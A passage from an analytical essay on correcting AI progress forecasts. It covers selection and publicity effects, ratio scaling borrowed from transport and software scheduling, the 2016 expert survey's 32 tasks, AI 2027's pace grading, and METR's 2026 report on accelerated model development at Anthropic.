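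Questions also have to be answerable, which excludes much of what people most want to know. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used software to write forecasting questions on current events, then filter them for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. After filtering and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained, about one in nine. People who write questions about AI face the same difficulty. A score on a mathematics test is easy to look up, but people would disagree about whether AI can do most of an accountant's job.

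The wait ratios collected so far also leave out physical tasks, although many definitions of AGI include physical work. If progress on vague or physical tasks has been slower than expected, leaving them out makes forecasts look later, relative to what happened, than they were overall. Hinton's prediction about radiologists is consistent with slower progress than expected, but one example can't establish a pattern.

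### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

We can see how much the choice of question matters when the same crowd forecasts several kinds of quantity. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Javier Prieto analysed the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. They fell into four categories:

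- scores on machine learning benchmarks
- computing power, such as the best performance per dollar of a graphics chip
- bibliometrics, meaning the number of new papers in a subfield
- economics, such as the market value of technology companies

For each question, Prieto calculated the percentile at which the outcome fell in the crowd's final distribution. These percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100 if the crowd is unbiased and well calibrated, and bunch near 100 if it underestimates progress. Across all 69 questions, they did not differ significantly from an even spread on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of values departs from an expected distribution.

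The overall result hid errors in opposite directions. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. It also overestimated the economic quantities, but by too little to rule out chance.

Prieto tested the difference between categories in two ways. The 95% confidence interval for the average percentile of benchmark questions did not overlap with the intervals for computing power or papers, and overlapped with the one for economics by only two percentage points. In a regression of percentile on category, the other three categories were all lower than benchmarks, each with a p-value below 0.01. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance if the questions were independent. But questions within a category often share causes, and with 69 questions in total, each category has only about 17 on average.

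The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other categories. Prieto doubts that some of them are informative about AI. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT. Prieto adds that nobody else has thoroughly checked his results.

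An earlier Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020 showed no bias in its 23 yes-or-no questions or its 11 numerical ones, but there were too few questions to compare by category.

The mix of question types can determine whether a correction moves forecasts earlier or later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that forecasters have a typical wait ratio of 0.6 on benchmarks and 1.4 on everything else. Averaging the logarithms gives an overall ratio of 1.18 if a fifth of the questions concern benchmarks, 0.92 if half do and 0.71 if four-fifths do. A reader would move the same forecasters' dates later in the first case and earlier in the other two.

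A pool of questions covering every topic might give yet another answer. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compares predictions on Metaculus and PredictionBook, another public forecasting site, and finds that people tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve "yes". Many such questions are about whether something new will happen, so the usual error may be to expect events too soon. This weakens the case that people habitually expect change too late.

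### Scoring and publicity

After a question resolves, someone has to decide whether to write about the result. Suppose the 100 unbiased forecasts with σ = 0.8 have all resolved, so early resolution is no longer a problem. About 19 events took less than half the predicted time, and about 19 took more than twice the predicted time. If journalists and researchers write up all the early surprises but only a quarter of the late ones, the published cases have a median wait ratio of 0.39.

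People probably notice surprising results more than missed predictions. A surprising result arrives on a particular day, usually with an announcement, but nothing happens on the day a prediction becomes late. Hinton's forecast is an exception because he is famous and gave a specific deadline.

Retelling can strengthen the impression that AI keeps surprising experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Its evidence includes the missed MMLU forecast, the 2023 results from Steinhardt's contest, and the jump in the FrontierMath record. The contest did produce misses, but it also produced an overestimate, and Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 held up well. The FrontierMath jump may well have been surprising, but we can't measure a forecasting error without a dated forecast to compare it with.

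Scoring can go wrong when the question or the measurement changes. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues, and most published scorecards leave these questions out. Some outcomes are also rough estimates. In a mid-year update, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gave a record for RE-Bench, the machine learning research benchmark. AI Digest's staff had read the figure off a graph by eye, and it covered five of the seven tasks.

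A new version of a benchmark can introduce error. Costa (2026) audited public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Among the seven systems with results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon, results rose 1.2 times as steeply on the new version, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a forecaster predicted that time horizons would double three times, and the old version showed that eightfold increase. The new version would show about a twelvefold increase. If progress was steady and the two versions agreed at the start, the forecaster would get a wait ratio of 0.83 instead of 1. The 95% confidence interval for the slope gives a ratio between 0.72 and 0.98, and with only seven systems the estimate could easily change.

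For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31 in percentage points but 0.98 in log-odds. The harder test therefore seems to exaggerate differences between models in percentage points but preserve them in log-odds. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 systems with results on both tests.

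Most of the quantitative results in the audit came from one source, METR's time horizon programme, which produced 52 of the 71. By a standard measure, the results were more concentrated than if two sources had each produced half. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis and doesn't present them as a complete record, so these shares describe only the audit. A flaw in METR's tasks would still affect most of the results at once.

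Some questions have become hard to resolve. Costa found no estimate of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the sample, including every one released in 2026. In Prieto's data, the crowd overestimated progress in computing power. If questions about training compute now go unresolved more often than questions about scores, future records will contain fewer of these overestimates.

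### Fixed lists and expected counts

The simplest protection is to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and then publish every result. The AI Digest survey came close to this. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, published while the survey's questions were still open, said the organisers would resolve all the forecasts at the end of the year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a successor survey on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Covering several kinds of outcome helps if the analyst reports each category separately or sets its weight in advance. Otherwise, five benchmark questions will affect the overall score more than one question about revenue.

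A researcher can compare the number of milestones forecasters expected by a given date with the number that occurred. If forecasters gave each of ten milestones a 20% chance of happening by then, they expected two. This comparison includes open questions as well as resolved ones, so early resolution doesn't distort it.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues applied this check to two surveys of machine learning researchers. For each milestone, they took the probability of arrival by 1 January 2022 from the respondents' combined forecast. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which each milestone arrived at random with its forecast probability, and counted the arrivals in each run. The resulting spread of counts, called a null distribution, shows what chance alone would produce if the forecasts were well calibrated.

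| Survey | Expected by 2022 | 95% range | Observed | Share of simulations with at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 | 95% |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 | 84% |

In both surveys, fewer milestones arrived than the researchers had expected, but the shortfall could easily be due to chance. For the 2016 survey, the probability of two or fewer milestones arriving was about one in six, using a rough binomial approximation.

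The two milestones that did arrive both came earlier than forecast. In 2016 the respondents' median date for AI beating professional testers at all Atari games was late 2033, and a system did so in March 2020. Their median for beating the best poker players was mid-2021, and that happened in July 2019. Counting from the survey, the actual waits were about 0.2 and 0.6 times the forecast waits. Someone who studied only these two milestones would conclude that the researchers' forecasts were far too late, although their forecasts taken together were slightly too early.

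The test can detect only a very large bias because so few arrivals were expected. For the 2016 survey, the count would have had to reach eight, twice the expected number, to exceed the 95% range. The simulation also draws each milestone independently, although one better model can achieve several at once, which would make the true range wider.

Some milestones may also have become feasible without anyone demonstrating them. The 2016 survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, but Zhang and colleagues counted a milestone only when someone had achieved it publicly. They suspected that language models could already write a good history essay or answer simple factual questions better than a person, but knew of no one who had tested this. Counting two such milestones would have made the 2016 total match the forecast almost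 exactly. The comparison also ends in January 2022, before most of the recent misses.

*Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* describes a similar simulation for 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. It also checks calibration directly by comparing the crowd's forecasts with the share of questions that resolved "yes". About half of the 50% confidence intervals included perfect calibration, as expected if the crowd was well calibrated, but there were too few questions to show that it was.

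### Errors on level questions fixed in advance

Many of the best-known misses were level forecasts, which resolve on a fixed date whether progress is fast or slow. Early resolution therefore can't explain the errors, and if the organisers also publish every result, publicity can't explain them either. Anyone who wants to correct AI forecasts can then argue that such errors must be real.

This argument holds fairly well for the 2021 contest. The organisers had chosen the four benchmarks and the deadlines in advance, and at least two of the four results for 2022 fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the questions independent, two or more misses would have happened about 5% of the time. They would be more likely if one advance in language models caused both. Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated test scores on questions with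 fixed dates.

The benchmark questions in the AI Digest survey were just as firmly fixed, but their median wait ratio was 0.94. Level questions are therefore evidence of a large bias in some years and almost none in another.

A fixed date protects against early resolution only if the scorer waits for it. Record scores never fall, so a forecast can prove too low months before the deadline, but no one can be sure it was too high until the deadline. If five of a forecaster's ten predictions for the end of December eventually prove too low and five too high, a scorer in September might already find three or four underestimates but couldn't yet confirm any overestimates. Todd's early check of forecasts for the end of 2026 has this problem, although an error as large as his on LiveCodeBench Pro would count as a miss on any date.

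The results also depend on which questions the organisers chose, even when those questions are fixed in advance. In Prieto's data, the same crowd forecast every category under the same rules. If Open Philanthropy had left the benchmarks out of the tournament, forecasters would have appeared to expect too much progress in AI.

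## Scaling a forecast by the ratio of actual to predicted waits

Scaling is the simplest way to use past errors. It multiplies a new forecast's wait by the typical wait ratio (actual wait divided by predicted wait) of earlier forecasts. Transport planners and software managers have long done something similar with their own schedules. For AI, the most useful test uses 32 tasks whose timing researchers forecast in 2016. Nearly half of those forecasts came due in 2026.

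### The calculation

Suppose four past forecasts have wait ratios of 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.25. Their typical ratio, r, is the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms:

r = exp((ln 0.4 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 1.25) / 4) = 0.67

The reader multiplies every point of the new forecast's wait by r, then counts forward from the day the forecaster made it. For a forecast from the start of 2026, this gives:

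| | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast wait in years | 5 | 12 | 30 |
| Wait × 0.67 | 3.3 | 8 | 20 |
| Corrected date | 2029 | 2034 | 2046 |

The range between the 10% and 90% points shrinks from 25 years to 17, but the 90% point is still six times the 10% point. Because ln(rT) = ln r + ln T for any wait T, scaling moves every point by the same amount on the logarithmic scale and leaves the spread σ unchanged.

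Four ratios are too few to estimate r precisely. A standard 95% interval for r runs from 0.30 to 1.50, so this reader can't be sure the forecast should move earlier.

The ratio r applies to the whole wait, counted from the date of the forecast. The 2016 survey's median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061, a wait of 45 years. With r = 0.5, the corrected wait is 22.5 years and the corrected date is 2039. An easy mistake is to halve only the 35 years that remain in 2026, which would give 2044 because it leaves the first ten years of the wait uncorrected.

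The reader also knows that the event hasn't happened yet. If σ is 0.7, the corrected forecast puts a 13% chance on dates that have already passed. Removing those dates and rescaling the remaining probabilities moves the median from 2039 to about 2042.

The assumption that errors are proportional to the wait matters most for distant dates. If events that forecasters put 4 years away arrive after 2, scaling moves events they put 40 years away to 20. But the forecasts might instead be 2 years too late at any distance. The distant events would then arrive after 38 years, and the scaled forecast would be 18 years too early.

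### Railways, roads and bridges

Planners of large transport projects tend to underestimate their cost and duration. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg describes a psychological cause, optimism, and a political one, deliberate misrepresentation. His remedy is reference class forecasting, which corrects an estimate using the results of similar past projects. The UK government's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* calls this taking an "outside view".

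The original British corrections come from Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*. They covered construction costs but not delays, for which he had too little data. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) fills that gap. It measures a project's schedule from the day of approval and defines the overrun as actual time divided by estimated time, minus 1. Adding the 1 back gives the wait ratio:

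| Type of project | Number | Median wait ratio | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Roads | 340 | 1.11 | 1.57 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| Buildings | 112 | 1.05 | 1.68 |
| IT | 1,318 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

Scaling a railway's five-year schedule would give a corrected median of six years. A planner who wanted to be 80% sure of finishing on time would allow eight years, a figure that also depends on the spread of past errors.

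The correction depends heavily on which projects count as similar. The median wait ratio is 1.00 for IT projects worldwide but 1.51 for the 36 British ones, so a British IT manager could justify either lengthening a schedule by about half or leaving it unchanged. The update treats fewer than 20 projects as too few for a reference class, so it recommends international data for British railways, which have only eight. The AI wait ratios collected earlier would barely meet this standard even if they were independent, which they aren't.

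The transport data also allow a rough check on whether errors grow in proportion to a project's length. Average cost overruns rise from 13% on three-year projects to 30% on ten-year ones, but the trend is no longer statistically significant after accounting for project type (p = 0.28). This supports using one ratio for short and long projects of the same type, although it concerns costs rather than delays.

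Reference class forecasting improved cost forecasts in a study of 420 Turkish building projects cited in the UK government's update. The update concludes, however, that the method beats others only when the past projects are similar, large and numerous enough. There is less experience with schedules. The British Treasury requires the method for costs, durations and benefits, but the transport department applies it only to costs (Park 2021, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*).

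### Software schedules

While transport planners look up a correction for each type of project, a software manager can calculate one for each developer. *Evidence Based Scheduling* (Joel on Software, 2007), an essay by Joel Spolsky, describes a system for calculating these individual corrections. Developers divide their work into tasks of at most 16 hours, estimate how long each will take and record how long it took. The estimate divided by the actual time is the developer's "velocity", which is the inverse of the wait ratio.

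Spolsky gives the example of a developer with velocities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. Their geometric mean is 0.58, so r is 1.7 and a task estimated at 8 hours should take about 14. Another developer's seven velocities range from 0.1 to 13. That developer's r is only 1.2, but a typical estimate is off by a factor of about five in either direction, so multiplying the estimates by 1.2 would barely help.

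To deal with this, the system divides each new estimate by a velocity drawn at random from the developer's history, then adds up the results. In one simulated run, five tasks estimated at 38 hours in total take 71 hours. Repeating this 100 times produces a distribution of finishing times that reflects both the developer's bias and their inconsistency. Spolsky, whose company sold the software, says the resulting schedules are extremely reliable but gives no test results.

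The system also discards velocities more than about six months old, because developers get better at estimating. This is hard to do for AGI forecasts. Any forecast made and resolved in the past six months had a very short wait, and forecasts with waits of ten years or more come from people who knew much less about AI. A reader therefore has to choose between recent errors and errors from forecasts with similarly long waits.

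Software tasks don't always run late, either. The Shape of Code's *over under estimation factor for most estimates* (2022) analyses 8,252 tasks that took at most a few hours each. Developers underestimated 30% of them, overestimated 33% and got 37% exactly right. Multiplying all these estimates by 1.7 would make most of them worse.

A correction for bias is more useful when it is separate from the correction for spread. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg divide the difference between actual and estimated effort by the smaller of the two. A task that takes three times its estimate scores +2, and one that takes a third of its estimate scores −2. The average score measures bias, and the standard deviation measures spread. For 145 software tasks, the average was −0.10 and the standard deviation was 0.51, so the estimates were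 slightly too high on average, but individual errors were much larger than the bias.

They also had 13 software professionals estimate the effort for a series of tasks and give a 90% range for each, with feedback after every task. On the last five tasks, the ranges contained the actual effort only 68% of the time. Ranges based on each person's own earlier errors contained the actual effort 82% of the time, but were about twice as wide.

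If there is reason to think a past bias won't continue, Jørgensen and Sjøberg advise setting the bias to zero but keeping the spread of past errors. A reader who thinks AI forecasters have learned from their recent misses could therefore keep the median date and widen the range around it.

### The 32 tasks from 2016

AI forecasters rarely have records like a developer's timesheet. The closest equivalent for long waits is AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the first round of the survey that produced the 2061 median. Each of the 352 respondents answered a random subset of the questions. For each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, some of them estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do it.

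Levermore (2023) scored these forecasts 6.5 years after the survey. Because the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year, Levermore treated a task as feasible within 5.5 years if someone had publicly achieved it within 6.5. By his estimate, the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and 10 were. Many of the judgements were difficult, so his 90% range for the actual number was 7 to 15.

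This looks better for the researchers than the shortfall that Zhang and colleagues found, but that count ended in January 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same 32 tasks separately and gave a year for each success. He counted 11 successes and dated seven of them to 2022 or 2023. The extra success was a high-school history essay.

Levermore also calculated the researchers' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and the researchers scored 0.21. When he divided all the predicted waits by 1.5, the score worsened to 0.29. Multiplying them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures).

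These scores depend on how Levermore filled in the missing probabilities. The survey gave only three points for each task, so he rounded down to the nearest one, or up to 10% if the chance was below that. For example, the researchers gave transcribing speech a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10. He counted the chance within 5.5 years as 10%, but a smooth curve through the median with σ = 0.6 gives 16%.

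Recalculating the scores from Levermore's published waits and verdicts gives smaller differences:

| Waits | Levermore's score | Recalculated with his rounding rule | Recalculated with smooth curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The original forecasts still score best, but reversing two or three verdicts could make the forecasts with longer waits score best instead. The scores are therefore weak evidence against a correction of this size.

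A reader of Levermore's analysis objected that the researchers' score of 0.21 was only slightly better than chance, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. That depends on what counts as guessing. Choosing at random between 10%, 50% and 90% would score 0.36 on average. Giving every task a 31% chance would have matched the researchers' score, although nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right number.

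Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks AI would be able to do first. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the evidence is weaker than his single shuffle implies.

### From a count to a ratio

The number of tasks AI reached gives a more direct estimate of r than the Brier scores do. If σ is the same for every task, the expected number within 5.5 years is

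N(r) = Σ Φ((ln 5.5 − ln m − ln r) / σ)

where m is a task's median forecast wait and the sum runs over all 32 tasks. One of the commonest answers in the survey was 5, 10 and 20 years for the three points, which implies a σ of 0.54. Some of the other answers are more spread out, so 0.6 is a reasonable value for the whole set.

With r = 1, the formula predicts 9.0 tasks, in line with Levermore's rougher estimate. To get 10 tasks, r has to be about 0.93. AI progress on these tasks was therefore slightly faster than the researchers expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the tasks were independent, the count would typically vary by about two in either direction, and Levermore's range of 7 to 15 is consistent with ratios above and below 1.

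The estimate also depends on the extra year for feasibility. If a task counts only from the day someone achieves it, AI reached 10 tasks in 6.5 years and r rises to 1.10, which makes the researchers look slightly too optimistic instead of slightly too pessimistic.

Alexander's dates give a wait ratio for each task that AI had reached. The ratios range from 0.5 for writing simple Python code to 1.2 for two other tasks, and their geometric mean is 0.76. But that mean leaves out the 21 tasks that AI had not yet reached. Applying the formula to all 32 tasks, with 11 successes in about seven years, gives a ratio of roughly 1.1.

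Scaling the 2016 forecast for high-level machine intelligence by 0.93 moves the median from 2061 to 2058. The researchers' own median moved much further, to 2042, by the December 2024 survey.

### When the ratio changes between surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly new respondents. ChatGPT appeared about three months later and, by Alexander's account, completed five of the tasks. The 2022 respondents had predicted waits of four to ten years for these tasks, so their wait ratios were about 0.03 to 0.06. The 2016 survey's ratios for the same five tasks were between 0.6 and 1.2.

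These five tasks exaggerate the difference, since they were among the first that AI could do after the new survey. But Alexander suggests a reason the ratio might really have changed. According to an observation called Platt's law, people always predict that transformative AI is about 30 years away. They may choose a number that sounds suitably distant and repeat it whenever someone asks.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2040 and a forecaster always says it is 30 years away. The ratio of actual to predicted wait is 1 for the 2010 forecast, 0.5 for the 2025 forecast, and 0.1 for the 2037 forecast. A correction learned from the 2010 forecast would leave the later ones unchanged, even though they are too long. Scaling works only if the predicted wait shrinks as the event approaches.

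Between 2016 and 2022, the survey respondents' median forecast for a typical task moved three years later. It would have moved six years if they had kept predicting the same wait, and not at all if they had kept predicting the same date. Some of the movement may have been a sensible response to slow progress on particular tasks. But the near-perfect ratio from 2016 is poor evidence that later forecasts by similar researchers need no correction.

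### The tasks due in 2026

Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median wait of ten years, so the researchers gave each an even chance of becoming feasible by mid-2026. They should have expected seven or eight. The 2023 gradings by Levermore and Alexander appear to be the latest that cover the full list, and they agree on all fifteen:

| Status in 2023 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reached | Create a new view of a scene from video; transcribe speech as well as a person; write simple Python code; answer open-ended factual questions; answer questions with no definite answer; explain its moves in a game |
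| Not reached, but disputed | Beat professional players at all Atari games |
| Not reached | Learn a language from subtitled films; read aloud indistinguishably from a person; play a randomly chosen computer game; win a 5 km race; assemble any LEGO set; write a top-40 song; imitate a Taylor Swift song; work out the physics of a virtual world |

The Atari task is disputed because Zhang and colleagues counted it as achieved in March 2020. AI had therefore completed six or seven of the fifteen tasks more than three years before they were due, and needed only one or two more to match the forecast.

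The total is probably higher now, since AI has become much better at producing speech and music. Researchers seem to have thought in late 2023 that AI could not yet produce a convincing song, since those surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 50% chance that it would create one indistinguishable from a popular musician's by 2028. Someone would have to check whether any public demonstration of the robot tasks meets the survey's conditions.

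Again with σ = 0.6, r would be about 1.16 if the final count is six, 1.05 if it is seven and 0.95 if it is eight. Chance alone could easily produce any count between 4 and 11, so only a very high or very low count would show a clear bias. Levermore's rule also allows another year for a laboratory to demonstrate a feasible task, so the count won't be final until mid-2027.

The expected number may be too high, because it comes only from respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. Their median forecast gave a 50% chance of a top-40 song within ten years, while the median among respondents given fixed horizons and asked for probabilities was 27.5%. Of the ten tasks Levermore checked, fixed horizons produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two. If the average probability across all fifteen tasks were 40% instead of 50%, the expected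 number would be six.

We can't tell from the ten-year tasks whether the same ratio applies to longer waits, but the rest of the list suggests it doesn't. In 2016, researchers' median forecast was that AI would take 50 years to devise and prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. If this meets the survey's standard, the wait ratio is about 0.2. It may not, because the task includes coming up with the theorem, and people had already posed those problems.

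At the other extreme, the researchers expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within four years. Both graders found that it had not done so by 2023, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is above 1.6. Multiplying every predicted wait by 0.93 would leave the mathematics forecast decades too late and make the Angry Birds forecast slightly worse.

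## AI 2027 as a running test of ratio scaling

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, then AI research, and by the end of the year becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans. The group calls this year-long climb the takeoff. Since February 2026 it has been scaling the forecast in public, comparing the scenario with events several times and stretching the remaining dates to fit the pace it measured.

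The scenario was faster than the group's median forecast. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the team on Astral Codex Ten, explains that co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication and that other members had later medians. The post suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Progress should therefore be slower than in AI 2027 even if the forecasters made no systematic error. If a milestone the scenario places in mid-2027 arrives in mid-2028, progress since April 2025 will have averaged 69% of the scenario's pace.

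### The February 2026 grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following that account and, if so, estimate how fast.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

They measure speed with a pace multiplier, p, so a date D in the scenario becomes

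corrected date = April 2025 + (D − April 2025) / p

This is ratio scaling with a wait ratio of 1/p. The group can measure p before the takeoff because the scenario also gives levels for earlier dates. Both slow and fast indicators count, so early resolution doesn't distort the result.

The indicators gave very different paces. In the table below, the last column applies the formula to each indicator separately.

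| Indicator | Scenario and outcome | Pace multiplier | Implied start of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% to 85% by mid-2025; reached 74.5% | 0.19 | 2034 |
| OpenAI's valuation | $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025; got there by October | about 0.33 | 2030 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Compared with the group's central model run | 1.04 | December 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Compared with the graph first published | 0.66 | November 2027 |
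| Speedup of software research from AI | Below the scenario's level | 0.17 | 2035 |

The first two multipliers can be calculated from the numbers shown. The two for time horizons come from the graders, and the blog Second Thoughts quotes the graders' figure for the software speedup. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion.

Some of these multipliers reflect more than the speed of progress. The time horizon has two multipliers because the group's original graph contained an error, and the result depends on which curve is treated as the forecast. The software speedup scored badly mainly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By the end of the year, they thought it was helping about as much as they had originally thought it was at the start of the year.

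They graded 15 quantitative predictions. When they averaged over categories, progress was 58–66% of the scenario's pace, and they chose 65% as the headline figure. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

The averages differ largely because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. In an invented example where the seven compute predictions average 95% and the other eight average 57.5%, the mean of all 15 is 75%. If compute is instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four also average 57.5%, the mean is 65%.

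Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category average because they are more sure how much compute there will be than how capable it will make AI, and they can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason to give compute less weight, but it doesn't settle how much weight the other categories deserve. Someone who thinks compute drives AI progress could defend the higher figures.

### From a pace to a takeoff date

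In the scenario, the takeoff starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33 months. At 65% of the pace, these waits become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029, as the graders say. Repeating the calculation for the other averages gives:

| Pace | Source | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average over categories | April 2028 | December 2029 |
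| 65% | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Every row uses the same scenario and outcomes, but the choice of average alone moves the start by 11 months and the end by almost a year and a half.

The graders then adjusted the scaled dates because they expected the growth of training compute and research staff to slow, which would slow progress unless AI itself made up the difference. They tuned the AI Futures Model, the group's simulation of AI development, to reproduce the scaled takeoff with no slowdown, then added the slowdown. This moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

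That adjustment has about the same effect as lowering the pace from 65% to 53%. It also drops simple scaling's assumption that the pace measured so far will continue. The model may slow the takeoff too much because it leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up computer hardware design.

### The pace in July and August 2026

In July, the graders added a note that newer data put the pace at around 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the next full update, gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the choice of indicators and average. At that pace, the formula puts the start of takeoff between March and October 2027.

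The set of graded predictions changed between the 65% and 75% figures, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. The AI Futures Project had removed the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the very slow result on SWE-bench Verified. Removing a slow benchmark raises the average, but removing compute predictions that were on pace would lower it, so the net effect is unclear.

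The largest error in August was on public attention to AI. The survey that the authors used to measure it showed no increase, even though they thought AI had become much more prominent. A pace of zero can't be converted into a date, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure.

The August update also forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 75% of the scenario's pace it would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The authors' own forecasts were mostly later:

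| Forecaster | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that nothing but technical limits slows development. They mainly extrapolate time horizons, company revenue and coding speedup. For example, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled the speed of coding, that the gain above normal speed would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This simple version gives May 2028, and the full model allows for faster growth along the way.

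Kokotajlo then moved the model's date forward by one month to account for the AI 2027 grading. Although he co-authored both the scenario and the method, he treated the pace multiplier as minor evidence.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The next large change came from METR, which had measured the time horizons. It spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 members of staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

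The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the score's growth rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR estimates that the growth rate increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the data gave increases between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

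Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further cautions from METR. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

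METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision but accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check. METR's judgement deserves weight because it had much better access than any previous outside forecaster. Still, the 80% is a guess by people who have seen data that nobody else can examine.

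### The November update

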